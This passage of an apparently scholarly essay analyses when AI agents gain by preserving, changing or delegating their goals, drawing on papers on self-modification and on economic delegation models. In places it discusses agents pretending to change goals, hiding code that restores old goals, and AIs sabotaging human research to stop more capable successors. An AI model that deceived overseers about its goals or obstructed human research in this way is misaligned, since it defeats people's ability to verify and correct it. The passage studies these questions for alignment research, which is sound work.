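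One test is a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid in which a diamond earns 1 per step and a rock earns −1, but a switch makes each rock appear to earn 10. Ordinary learners exploited the false rewards in this and the other test environments. The agents with the check did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, across four grids and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each.

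The method works only if the agent's current values are nearly right, so Opryshko and colleagues first train the agent on experience that contains no false rewards. An agent that started out valuing rocks would presumably screen out the user's correction the way this one screens out false rewards. Here, too, the designers added the check, and the agents discount by a constant factor γ. The experiments are evidence that judging changes by present values can keep a system's goals stable, but not that a system would adopt this rule on its own or use it to correct sliding discount weights.

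### How small errors can grow

Theorem 16 assumes an agent that always chooses the best available action, which no real system does. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens if its choices are slightly worse than the best. They suppose that, judged from the first step, the agent's whole course of action falls short of the best by at most ε. After it has been able to modify itself for some time, it may be doing much worse. Judged afresh from step t, the worst-case expected loss is

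ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to a cap of 1/(1−γ),

where the cap is everything the agent could still have gained.

This is because the first self heavily discounts distant steps. A loss of size L that begins at step t counts for only γᵗ⁻¹L at the first step. The agent's total error at the first step is at most ε, so L can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹.

For example, let ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, so that the most the agent can gain from any point is 10. Suppose each policy hands over to the next, and the agent acts perfectly for 66 steps and earns nothing after that. From step 67 onwards it loses the full 10. Discounted to the first step, that loss is only 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or about 0.0096, so the first self still accepts the plan as within 0.01 of the best.

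Slight errors in an agent's utility function or in its beliefs about the environment do not grow in this way. Tětek and colleagues also consider agents that choose perfectly but have one of these errors. The table shows the researchers' upper bounds on the loss, again with γ = 0.9 and errors of 0.01.

| Source of error | Step 1 | Step 31 | Step 51 | Step 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choices | 0.01 | 0.24 | 1.94 | 10 |
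| Wrong utility function | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Wrong beliefs | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

A wrong discount factor behaves like the last two rows. Suppose the designers wanted δ = 0.6 but the agent has δ = 0.5, and it faces the choice between 16 and 30 every week. Each Tuesday it takes the 16, though waiting for the 30 is worth 18 by the designers' weights. It loses 2 every time, and the loss stays the same size because the agent sees nothing wrong with its discount factor and so has no reason to change it.

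This result applies to a discount factor that is wrong but constant. Tětek and colleagues assume exponential discounting throughout, so they offer no such guarantee for hyperbolic discounting, where the weights shift as time passes.

The growing loss is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent would decline so far. They contrast it with the loss of agents that cannot modify themselves, which stays within ε. The contrast holds if an agent that cannot modify itself remains nearly optimal at every step, as it might if the same decision procedure kept making its choices. But if it only had to be nearly optimal at the start, its fixed policy could contain the same collapse at step 67, since a policy can specify different actions at different times. Because of discounting, a collapse that late barely lowers the value measured at the start, whether or not self-modification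 causes it.

When ε is zero, their theorem reduces to Theorem 16 and has a shorter proof, although they state that the result then holds only with probability 1. Both papers assume that every observation has a positive probability, so this qualification should make no difference over any finite number of steps. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the formal results on self-modification as conditional on assumptions of this kind. It lists as an open problem how to test whether a system keeps to its required behaviour through repeated revisions.

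The prediction that a hyperbolic agent will repair itself is also weaker if the agent chooses imperfectly. Monday's self gains 2 by making Tuesday's self wait. If its design guarantees only that its choices fall short of the best by no more than 3, it may leave its preferences alone. The agent is certain to rewrite itself only when its largest possible error is smaller than the gain.

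## Cases in which an agent gains by having its goals changed

An agent can do better by its old goals after adopting new ones if the change itself brings the benefit. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) give an example in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*. A villain with a gun and a scanner that reads utility functions will destroy everything the agent values unless it adopts a different function. Nothing the agent does with its old goals intact will satisfy the villain. When goals affect the world only through the agent's own later actions, an agent that foresees its later choices and judges them by its present goals has no reason to change those goals. As the paper points out, it could take the actions the new goals would lead to while keeping the old ones.

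The puzzle also assumes that an agent whose goals don't change will later act as it now wants. On Monday the agent can't rely on this, because on Tuesday it will take the 16.

The table sorts the exceptions by how the condition fails. The last column gives the feature of the 2016 model that excludes each exception from Everitt and colleagues' proof that realistic agents keep their goals.

| How the condition fails | Example | What excludes it from the proof |
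|---|---|---|
| The agent cares which goals it has | a wish to become compassionate | utility does not depend on modifications |
| Storing the goals uses resources | a clause that will almost never apply | storage is free |
| Others respond to the goals | a visible taste for revenge | observations do not depend on modifications |
| The same goals will later favour other choices | sliding hyperbolic weights | one constant discount factor |

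### Goals about goals, and goals that take up memory

In his AGI-08 talk, Omohundro gave three such cases and traced them all to utility functions being physically stored in the world. In one, an agent's utility is the total future time during which its stored utility function has the value zero, so it does best by overwriting the function with zero. Omohundro doubted that anyone would want to build such an agent.

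*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes an agent whose final goal (a goal it pursues for its own sake) is to become an agent that values compassion. Bostrom's human example is someone who decides to have a child. They expect to value the child for its own sake one day, though they may not like children now. They may want to become a person who cares in that way, or they may want the life of a parent and accept that their values will change as a result.

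Omohundro's second exception is a utility function so large that storing it is a burden. Bostrom adds that the agent should weigh the resources needed to store part of the function against the chance that the part will ever matter. If a part has a one-in-a-million chance of mattering and would then be worth 1,000 units of utility, the expected value of keeping it is 0.001 units, and an agent with a better use for the memory will delete it. Omohundro thought this situation was unlikely to arise often.

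Some apparent exceptions involve no change of goals. A chess program might stop playing and instead increase the number in the register that counts its wins. Miller and colleagues think the program's goal was always a high number in the register, and that its designers were mistaken about it. An agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false also keeps the same goals when it finds a proof.

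### Goals that other agents can see

In the third exception, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, an agent adds a term to its utility function that values harming whoever harms it, even when doing so also hurts the agent. It then reveals the term to a possible attacker, who may not attack if they believe it. Bostrom treats this as one case of social signalling. An agent that partners do not trust will miss good deals, so it might make honouring its commitments a final goal and let others verify the change. *AGI Safety Literature Review* gives the same example for contracts.

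Other agents may also care about the goals themselves. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes an agent that wants only paperclips and meets a far more intelligent agent, which can read its source code and orders it to value ecosystems instead. The paperclip agent still chooses the answer it expects to lead to more paperclips. If refusing would mean the end of the agent and its factories, obeying may well lead to more.

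Miller and colleagues build mainly on Shulman's case. In one of their games, Alice chooses whether to be nice or mean to an AI that would gladly reward her for being nice. But once she has been nice, the AI has nothing to gain by rewarding her. Alice foresees this and is mean. Threatening to punish her for being mean fails for the same reason, since the AI would lose something by punishing her and it would be too late to change her choice. The AI would do better with both promises and threats if it visibly gave itself a strong dislike of breaking its word.

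They also describe two agents that must agree how to split $100 or get nothing. A stubborn agent, one that would find anything below $80 unbearable, can probably get $80, but two stubborn agents get nothing. Suppose ordinary agents split the money evenly with each other and accept $20 from a stubborn one. If a share s of the population is stubborn, a stubborn agent expects 80(1−s) dollars and an ordinary one expects 50(1−s) + 20s. The stubborn agent expects more as long as s is below 0.6. When s reaches 0.6, both kinds expect $32, while everyone would have had $50 if no agent had become stubborn.

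Being unable to lie can also hurt an AI. Suppose an AI must defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong goes away, one who knows it is weak destroys it, and one who can't tell raids the fields. An AI that cannot lie will say so when the castle is strong, so its silence reveals a weak one. If a raid does 10 units of damage and destruction does 100 (numbers added here for illustration), the AI that cannot lie suffers 50 units on average, while one that everyone knows can lie suffers only 10.

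A stranger proposal is for an agent to exploit other agents' hostility. A paperclip maximiser that expects enemies could make itself hate green paperclips and let them see the change. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would serve its original goal by increasing the number of paperclips.

In all these cases, the best change depends on how well the agent understands the other agents, so Miller and colleagues conclude that an AI's goals may come to depend on its intelligence. This contradicts the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in any environment. They also expect the pressure to change goals to vary with the environment. An AI far more powerful than everyone else has no need to influence how others treat it. But if many AIs with the same technology compete for scarce resources,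 a slight disadvantage is fatal, and no agreement limits the competition, each AI might give up nearly all of its original goals for whatever goals make others treat it best. That forecast requires all of those conditions, and Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the AIs might find a way to coordinate.

### When a dislike of paying blackmail helps

Miller and colleagues give no numbers for a public dislike of giving in to blackmail, but a simple example shows when an agent would gain from this change to its goals.

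Suppose an agent has assets worth 100, and a blackmailer can threaten to destroy assets worth 60 unless the agent pays 30. Under the agent's original goals, paying leaves it with 70 and refusing leaves it with 40, so it pays, and a blackmailer who foresees this will make the threat.

Now let the agent subtract 100 from its utility whenever it pays a blackmailer. Paying scores 70 − 100 = −30 and refusing still scores 40, so it will refuse. (Any penalty above 30 would do.) If the blackmailer sees the change in time and stays away, the agent keeps all 100. If the blackmailer carries out the threat anyway, the agent is left with 40. Let p be the chance that the blackmailer stays away. By the original goals, the change is then worth

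100p + 40(1−p) = 40 + 60p,

compared with 70 for an agent that pays. The change helps only if p is above one half.

| Chance that the blackmailer stays away | Value of the change by the old goals | Gain over paying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 88 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 52 | −18 |
| 0 | 40 | −30 |

In general, if the demand is x and the threatened harm is h, the chance of deterrence must be above 1 − x/h for the agent to gain. If a blackmailer asks for 6 and threatens the same harm of 60, the chance that he is deterred must be more than 90%. Small demands are the hardest to answer this way because the agent loses so little by giving in.

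A blackmailer who does not know about the change will still make the threat, and the agent will refuse and end up with 40. To be deterred, the blackmailer must also believe that the change will last. The altered agent will not remove the penalty itself, because it would then pay, which it now scores at −30. But its earlier self might have arranged for the penalty to expire automatically, and a blackmailer who suspects this may make the threat anyway.

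The order of events also matters. A blackmailer could have given itself a fixed desire to carry out threats before the agent made its change. If it threatens everyone it meets, p is zero, and the agent loses 30 because it can't pay. Two bargainers who both insist on $80 reach the same deadlock.

The change may also do harm when nobody is making threats. Miller and colleagues point out that blackmail is hard to define, since a café also withholds something to get money when it won't hand over a coffee until the customer pays $3.95. If the agent has a one-in-ten chance of ever meeting a blackmailer, and p is 0.8, the change is worth 1.8. An agent whose aversion was broad enough to spoil ordinary purchases or alliances could easily lose more than that.

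### The later self as the other party

Time-inconsistency belongs with these cases in one respect, because the agent gains by its present standards if its successor has a different utility function. The other party here is the agent's own later self, so the agent would gain from a rewrite even if no one else existed to read its code.

Miller and colleagues overlook this possibility. They expect an AI to want a new utility function if adopting it would better serve the old one, and they think this will usually require that the AI care how other agents treat it and that others can at least partly observe its utility function. An agent with sliding weights needs neither condition, unless its later selves count as other agents, as they do in Miller and Yampolskiy's earlier paper. Miller and colleagues also reason that changing its function would set an AI's future self at odds with its present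 one, but with sliding weights, leaving the function alone has that effect. They expect an AI that quickly became supreme to keep its goals, but a supreme AI with sliding weights would still have to deal with later selves whose goals differ from its own.

Shulman's case is the opposite in another respect, because the change alters how the agent ranks outcomes. If an agent adopts a taste for revenge, its successor will prefer costly revenge after an attack, while the original agent would have preferred to let the matter drop. An agent that freezes its discount curve keeps its ranking of dated outcomes and discards the rule that its successor would otherwise have inherited.

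*Corrigibility Transformation* proposes a test for whether a goal rewards tampering with itself. The test caps the value of having changed the goal at the value of having kept it, and the goal fails if this changes the set of best actions. If the blackmailer is certain to stay away, changing to a dislike of paying is worth 100 and keeping the old goal is worth 70. With the cap, both are worth 70, so making the change is no longer the only best action, and the old goal fails. If Monday's goal is the formula 1/(1+t), it fails too, because the cap lowers the value of a rewrite from 10 to 8, which is what the agent gets without one. But if Monday's goal is the ranking of dated outcomes, the rewrite preserves the goal, so the cap doesn't apply.

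The second description fits the reasoning behind goal preservation better. An agent preserves a goal so that its successors will bring about the outcomes it now wants, and keeping the formula doesn't achieve that. On this reading, freezing the curve is an instance of goal preservation. It would look like an exception to anyone who checked only whether the stored code had changed, and a designer who locked the code to keep an AI's goals stable would also lock in the reversals.

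Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button that preserves it. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* implies that she isn't irrational if she leaves the button alone. A critic objects that she makes her mistake when she decides not to press it, because at that moment she still wants a blue wall and keeping the goal is a necessary means to getting one. If the critic is right, then by the same standard Monday's agent should rewrite its successor, since it will not get the 30 without a rewrite or some other form of commitment.

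An agent that preserves its current preferences is not necessarily sensible. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares normally about pleasure and pain, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. On any other day, he would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. When Tuesday arrives, he cares about that day normally and would gladly take Wednesday's pain instead. He is therefore time-inconsistent, and if he could rewrite himself on a Monday, he would gain, judged by his Monday preferences, from making his Tuesday self go through with the agony. Bostrom takes no position on whether such a man is irrational, but sees no reason he could not be highly intelligent.

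### Getting others to believe the change

An agent that changes its goals to influence others would usually do even better by only pretending to change them. It would get the same treatment and could still pursue its original goals. Other agents know this, so they will look for evidence that is hard to fake.

Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could show its code, rewrite the code to make its goals easier to read, or submit it to a program that reports only the utility function. Its behaviour will also reveal some of its goals, unless it often acts against its own interests to hide them. Once AIs can offer such evidence, one that offers none will look dishonest. Reputation also becomes less useful. An AI that cheats today can regain trust tomorrow by altering itself, so others have less reason to think that it fears losing its reputation.

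Even when an agent's code is readable, its earlier self might have hidden a program in it that restores the old goals once the earlier self has what it wanted. The altered agent doesn't want the old goals back, so it must spend resources looking for such a program. That search, along with others' suspicion that the program exists, makes the change less valuable.

An agent that freezes its discount curve does not need to convince its later self, and its Monday self does not want to plant a switch that would bring back the preference reversal.

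### Changes that the old goals would condemn

A first change that is good by the agent's old goals may still lead to a terrible second one. In an example from Miller and colleagues, an AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants thumbtacks form an alliance, and each adopts a utility function that weights the two products equally. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt the same preferences.

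Suppose the paperclip AI would have ended with 30 paperclips on its own, and expected the alliance to produce 40 paperclips and 40 thumbtacks. It therefore expected to gain 10 paperclips by joining. War with the third AI would leave 20 of each product, while surrender would leave 60 thumbtacks and no paperclips. Under the shared function, war is worth 20 and surrender is worth 30, so both allies surrender. The AI that originally wanted paperclips ends up with none and now hates them.

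As a safeguard, Miller and colleagues propose that when the AI makes the first change, it also give itself a strong dislike of any later change that would be a loss under its original goal. In the example, it would then fight and keep 20 paperclips. But the safeguard makes it a worse ally, because the thumbtack AI has less reason to trust a partner whose new affection for thumbtacks still depends on its older affection for paperclips.

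The safeguard would not stop an agent with sliding weights from changing its mind. It checks proposed changes against the agent's past utility functions, and this agent's formula has never changed. To bind Tuesday's self, the safeguard would have to refer to Monday's ranking of dated outcomes, and an agent that could install that reference could fix its weights to calendar dates directly.

### Keeping a resolution instead

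The agent may not need new goals if it can decide what to do and stick to it. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice, and Skalse and Abate's resolute policy is a version of it. A resolute agent decides on Monday to wait, waits on Tuesday and collects the 30, without paying for a commitment or needing a rewrite. The first premise of the argument for self-modification is that the later self will choose differently, which is false of a resolute agent.

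Tuesday's self needs a reason to go along with this. The philosopher David Gauthier argued that an agent is rational to keep to a plan if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan. In Lattimore and Hutter's three-step game, the second self meets this condition, because without a plan the first self would have left it with nothing. Tuesday's self does not meet it, because without a plan it would have had the 16 it prefers. If the same choice recurred every week, waiting could meet the condition, because each self would gain more from next week's self than it lost by waiting.

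Gauthier's test also does little to protect an agent from blackmail. Suppose an agent resolves never to pay and the blackmailer makes the threat anyway. Refusing now leaves the agent with 40, whereas without the resolution it would have paid and kept 70. By the test, it should give up the resolution and pay. A blackmailer who knows the agent reasons this way is not deterred. A penalty for paying, written into the agent's utility function, would still make it refuse.

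An agent that always kept its resolutions would get the same results as one that changed its goals, if others could see that it decides this way. Bostrom makes a related point about evidential decision theory, on which an agent should choose the act that would be the best news. An agent that follows this theory might adopt altruistic goals because doing so would be evidence that similar agents elsewhere were doing the same. Bostrom notes that it could get an equivalent result by acting at every moment as if it had those goals.

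How much an agent gains by changing its goals depends partly on its decision theory. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* suggests that working out which theory is correct may be crucial for predicting how a superintelligent AI would reason. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that this question is relevant to blackmail but leave it aside.

Not every agent can choose to be resolute, however. An agent built to reconsider at every step and take whatever then looks best may decide on Monday to stick to a plan, but it will abandon the plan on Tuesday if another option then looks better. To become resolute, it would have to modify itself by replacing the rule that determines its future choices.

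## Economic models of handing decisions to a successor with other preferences

An agent that cannot trust itself to keep a resolution may be able to put someone else in charge. Economists call the one who delegates a decision the principal, and in several of their models the principal can do best by appointing someone whose preferences differ from its own.

Suppose a present-biased principal has β = 0.5 and δ = 1, and faces a task that would lose it 6 units of utility next period and gain it 10 the period after. Today the principal halves both amounts because both lie in the future, so it values the task at −3 + 5 = 2. Next period the loss is immediate and the task is worth −6 + 5 = −1, so the principal's next self will refuse it. An exact copy will refuse too, since it applies the same formula from its own present. A successor with a present bias of β′ values the task at −6 + 10β′, so it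 will do the task if β′ is above 0.6 and is indifferent at exactly 0.6. A sophisticated principal will give up as much as 2 units today to put a successor that will do the task in charge.

For this one task, a successor with β′ = 0.65 is as good as one with β′ = 0.95. The exact value of β′ matters more if the principal doesn't know which task will come up. Suppose the task always pays 10, but its cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. Today's principal wants its successor to accept every task that costs less than 10, but the successor will accept only those that cost less than 10β′. On average, the successor's choices are worth 2.5β′ − 1.25β′² to today's principal.

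| Successor's β′ | Highest cost it accepts | Average value to today's principal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (a copy) | 5 | 0.94 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 1.05 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.25 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 0.94 |

The best successor has β′ = 1, which is also what the principal would get by freezing its own discount curve. A successor with β′ = 1.5 overcorrects. It will accept a cost of 14 for a payment of 10, and it leaves the principal no better off than a copy of itself would. Any β′ between 0.5 and 1.5 is better than a copy, so the principal has a wide margin for error.

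### Inconsistency without a change of preferences

A government can have the same problem even if its preferences never shift. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, call a policy consistent if each period's decision is the best one given what has already happened and that the government will make later decisions in the same way. They show that a consistent policy generally fails to maximise the government's own objective. People act on what they expect the government to do later. By the time the government decides, they have already acted, so it ignores how their expectations of its decision affected what they did.

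One of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose, for illustration, that houses there are worth 4 to the settlers, a flood would cost them 15, and dams would cost the government 10. Once the houses exist, a government that cares about total welfare will spend 10 to avert a loss of 15. The settlers foresee this and build, and society ends up 6 worse off than if the plain had stayed empty. A successor that counted only half of the settlers' losses would value the flood damage at 7.5, less than the cost of the dams, and would refuse to build them. If the settlers know this, they won't build on the plain, so the successor never has to leave houses unprotected.

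The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) distinguishes this problem from Strotz's, in which the inconsistency comes from preferences that change over time. In Kydland and Prescott's problem, it comes from the constraints that other people's expectations place on the government. An agent with sliding weights can remove its inconsistency by freezing them, but this wouldn't help the government, whose preferences are the same before and after the settlers build. The government gains only from a successor with different preferences, much as an agent may gain by changing its goals to deter a threat.

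Taxes on savings work the same way. Before people save, the government wants a moderate tax on capital, since a high one would discourage saving. Once they have saved, the capital already exists, so a government that needs enough money will tax all the income from it before it taxes wages. People who expect this save nothing. Kydland and Prescott suggest that a majority of workers might therefore choose a constitution that stops them from expropriating capital owners, because the extra saving would raise workers' wages.

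### A central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does

Kydland and Prescott's main example is inflation. Workers and firms agree on wages in advance, according to the inflation they expect. If inflation turns out higher, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more people. The Academy writes unemployment as

u = u* − α(π − E(π)),

where u* is the rate to which unemployment tends, π is inflation, E(π) is expected inflation and α measures how strongly surprises affect hiring. Society wants to keep down the loss

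L = ½(u − ku*)² + ½γπ²,

where γ is the weight on inflation, and k is below 1 because society would like unemployment to be lower than u*.

Let u* = 6, k = 0.5, α = 1 and γ = 1, so that unemployment tends to 6% and society would like 3%. If everyone expects zero inflation, the policymaker gains by creating some. But wage setters foresee this and raise their expectations until the policymaker no longer wants to surprise them. That happens when inflation reaches α(1−k)u*/γ, or 3% here. Unemployment stays at 6% and the loss is 9, compared with 4.5 if the policymaker could bind itself to zero inflation.

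Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can do better by appointing a central banker who puts "too large" a weight on inflation. If the banker's weight is γ′, inflation in the example falls to 3/γ′. If nothing unexpected happened, the best appointee would care only about inflation.

Rogoff's ideal banker is less extreme because the economy suffers shocks. Suppose that after wages are fixed, an event such as a rise in the oil price pushes unemployment up or down, typically by 2 points (a variance of 4), and the banker then chooses inflation. Society would like the banker to offset half of each shock by letting inflation vary. A banker with weight γ′ offsets only 1/(1+γ′) of it. Working through the algebra, society's expected loss is

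4.5 + 4.5/γ′² + 2(γ′² + 1)/(γ′ + 1)².

The second term comes from average inflation and the third from the shocks.

| Who decides | Average inflation | Share of each shock left in unemployment | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banker with society's weight, γ′ = 1 | 3% | 50% | 10 |
| γ′ = 3 | 1% | 75% | 6.25 |
| γ′ = 5 | 0.6% | 83% | 6.12 |
| γ′ = 20 | 0.15% | 95% | 6.33 |
| Banker who cares only about inflation | 0% | 100% | 6.50 |
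| Binding rule that offsets half of each shock | 0% | 50% | 5.50 |

The best appointee has a weight of about 5. A banker slightly stricter than society is always an improvement, because average inflation falls and the response to shocks barely worsens. Society's own response is already the best one, so a small departure from it does almost no harm. When the banker is already very strict, average inflation is so close to zero that further strictness barely lowers it but continues to worsen the response to shocks. Rogoff proved that, in general, the ideal weight is larger than society's but finite.

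Even the best of these bankers does worse than the binding rule. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* shows that society can close the gap by changing the appointee's target and leaving its weights alone. The target should equal the best inflation rate minus the expected bias. In the example, a banker with γ′ = 1 who aimed for −3% would produce zero inflation on average, offset half of each shock, and bring the loss down to 5.50. This works as long as one period's unemployment does not carry over into the next. Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, defend the stricter banker for cases where wage setters learn something about the shock before they sign contracts. The bias then varies from one period to the next, and a fixed target can't cancel it.

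A lasting change in the economy can also make an appointee unsuitable. In *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues found that when a central bank cannot bind itself and buyers become permanently less ready to switch between products, inflation overshoots before settling at a higher long-run rate. They estimate a large welfare loss compared with inflation targeting. In the simpler example, if the gap between u* and society's preferred rate grew from 3 points to 4, the banker aiming for −3% would produce inflation of 1%. The principal therefore has to decide how much freedom to leave its successor. In *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2003) weigh the benefit of letting a policymaker use private information against the temptation to inflate.

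### Delegating against rivals

A firm's owner can gain by hiring a manager who does not want to maximise profit. Suppose two firms choose their output at the same time, the price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 40 to make. Each firm's best output is half of what remains after subtracting its unit cost and its rival's output from 100. Each firm therefore makes 20 units, the price is 60, and each earns 20 per unit, or 400 in total.

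Now one owner hires a manager who acts as if the unit cost were 25. The owner could arrange this by paying a bonus of 15 for each unit and lowering the manager's fixed salary to match. This manager makes 30 units. The rival anticipates the higher output and cuts its own to 15. The price falls to 55, and the owner earns 15 × 30 = 450, while the rival earns 225. Having a manager who acts as if costs were lower is profitable only because the rival responds by producing less.

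The economist John Vickers published the idea in 1985. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked out what happens when both owners choose their managers' incentives. In this example, each owner's choice is the best reply to the other's when both managers act as if the cost were 28.

| One firm's profit | Rival's manager uses the true cost, 40 | Rival's manager acts as if it were 28 |
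|---|---|---|
| Own manager uses the true cost, 40 | 400 | 256 |
| Own manager acts as if it were 28 | 448 | 288 |

An owner earns more with the distorted manager whatever the rival does, so both owners appoint one and each earns 288 instead of 400. Customers benefit because the price drops from 60 to 52.

When firms sell somewhat different products and set prices instead of quantities, owners want managers who are less aggressive than a profit maximiser. A manager who acts as if costs were higher charges more, and the rival then charges more too. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, found that delegation brings quantity-setting firms closer to perfect competition and price-setting firms closer to collusion. So predicting which preferences an agent would give its successor requires knowing how its rivals would respond. Fershtman and Judd also found that owners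 distort incentives less when they are unsure what their costs will be, and more when the two firms' costs tend to move together.

### How an appointment can fail

A secret appointment doesn't change how others act. If the rival doesn't know about the new manager, it keeps making 20 units. The manager who thinks the cost is 25 then makes 27.5, the price drops to 52.5, and the owner earns about 344 instead of 400. Secretly appointing a strict central banker is worse still. Suppose wage setters expect 3% inflation and the banker has γ′ = 5. With no shock, the banker chooses 1% inflation, unemployment rises to 8%, and society's loss is 13, compared with 9 if it had appointed nobody.

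The present-biased principal does not have this problem, because its successor does the task whether or not anyone is watching.

These principals will all later want to take the decision back. Once the rival has settled on 15 units, the owner would earn about 506 by overruling the manager and making 22.5. If the rival expects that, it won't cut back in the first place. Once wages are fixed, society would like to replace the strict banker with a laxer one. The present-biased principal's next self would give up as much as 1 to get out of the task, so dismissing the successor has to carry a penalty of more than 1.

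The next self might also bribe the successor, and this can work if the successor is only just patient enough to do the task. If the successor judges the task by the same costs and payments, doing it is worth 10β′ − 6 to the successor. With β′ = 0.65 that is 0.50, so an immediate payment of 0.75 would persuade it to refuse. A successor with β′ above 0.7 would demand more than the next self is willing to pay.

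Kydland and Prescott propose making rules slow to change. Congress, for instance, could legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. For the principal with β = 0.5, a delay of one period would be enough. All of its selves agree about matters that lie entirely in the future, because β then applies equally to everything. By the time a self wants to dismiss the successor, the delay makes it too late for the dismissal to affect this task. An agent with hyperbolic weights would need a longer delay, since its selves still disagree slightly about distant dates.

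The principal must also be fairly sure of the successor's aims. Suppose appointing the successor gains today's principal 2 if its aims are as expected, but with probability p it turns out to have other aims and does damage worth 20. The expected value of appointing it is then 2(1−p) − 20p, which is positive only if p is below 1/11, or about 9%.

### Why an AI might not build an improved successor

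In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), law professor Salib argues that self-improvement would be too risky for most AI systems. He reasons that a more capable system is dangerous to whoever creates it, including a less capable AI, unless the creator can make it share the creator's goals. He is disputing a common assumption among researchers who worry about AI, that a system able to improve itself would do so because greater ability helps with almost any goal.

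An AI that copies its goal into a successor may still create a competitor. Suppose an AI gets credit only for the paperclips it makes itself. If it gives a more capable system the same objective, the new system gets credit only for its own paperclips and competes with the first. Salib expects such self-referring goals to be common, because a system would learn very little from a training signal that rewarded it whenever anyone in the world made a paperclip.

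Sharing a single objective would not be enough for the two systems either, because a trained system may come to value something that was only correlated with reward in training. Salib mentions an AI that other researchers trained to open chests with keys. It was rewarded only for opening chests, but keys were scarce, and it learned to collect all of them. In a new environment with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. An AI that had learned to value bending metal into paperclips might likewise train a successor that preferred to cast them. The successor would be an improvement by the original objective but a failure by its creator's learned goal. To avoid this, the creator would have to read its own learned goals, which are spread over billions of parameters and which researchers also struggle to read.

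Whether an AI holds back then depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: to see the risk, to improve itself, and to give a successor its own goals. Salib thinks seeing the risk is the easiest and aligning a successor the hardest, since most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the technology, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicted that progress would level off around human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". Models have become far better at AI research since he wrote, but people still decide whether to build the next one, so this progress doesn't test his prediction.

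A time-inconsistent agent puts its goals at risk even by staying as it is, which Salib treats as the safe alternative to building a successor. The principal with β = 0.5 already has a successor in its own next self, which it knows will refuse the task. A replacement would need only a different attitude to delay, not greater ability, and a successor no stronger than its creator would be easier to contain. The new discounting need not be accurate either, as the table of β′ values shows. The danger is that other preferences might change too. If discounting is a single number in the system's code, the system can alter that number and leave the rest alone. If it is a learned tendency, the agent would have to retrain itself and might come out with other goals as well. Salib's argument would then apply in full, and the third premise of the argument for self-modification, that the agent can change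 its later self's preferences, would hold only in a weak sense.

Competition could push AIs into building successors that none of them wanted, as it pushes both owners in a duopoly into hiring aggressive managers. Salib thinks AIs might avoid this more easily than people do, because there would be few of them at first and they could show each other their code. They might then even sabotage human research to prevent more capable systems. Readable code would help AIs verify an agreement not to build successors. But in the duopoly, hiring an aggressive manager pays only if the rival can see it, so without an agreement, readable code would also make building an aggressive successor more attractive.

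### From equilibrium to actual agents

Salib knew of only one earlier academic paper that formally examined whether an AI would want to improve itself, an economic model by Joshua Gans. Gans assumed that the AI could improve itself only by creating narrower systems that specialise in gaining power, and that it could not solve the alignment problem. Salib calls both assumptions strong. The model does not cover an AI that could align its successor or adjust its own discounting.

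The models of delegation are also conditional, since they show only which successor a principal would choose if it knew the candidates' preferences and correctly foresaw how everyone would respond. They can be used to correct predictions about artificial agents, such as that a consistent agent would never want a successor with other goals, or that an agent that wants a stricter successor would want the strictest one. But the models cannot show that a given system would compare successors at all.

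Central banks are the best evidence that delegation works once it is arranged. According to the Academy, studies across countries and over time support the view that independent central banks can lower inflation without raising average unemployment, although countries that dislike inflation may also be more willing to make their banks independent. But governments were slow to delegate even when they had a reason to. Most of the reforms came in the 1990s, after two decades in which many governments had promised low inflation and failed to deliver it. Countries such as New Zealand and Sweden drew heavily on the economists' work.

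Kydland and Prescott also simulated a policymaker that learns from experience. It estimates how firms invest, sets the tax credit that would be best if they kept behaving that way, finds that they have adapted, and estimates again. This process usually converged on a consistent policy that did worse than another simple rule, typically by a wide margin. In one run, the first two rounds improved results, but the policy eventually became worse than leaving the tax credit alone. In another, the process never settled and the fluctuations kept growing. An AI that learned other agents' reactions in this way could also settle into the outcome it would get without commitment, because the procedure never includes the option of handing the decision to a different kind of successor.

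## Whether people with reversing preferences pay to bind themselves

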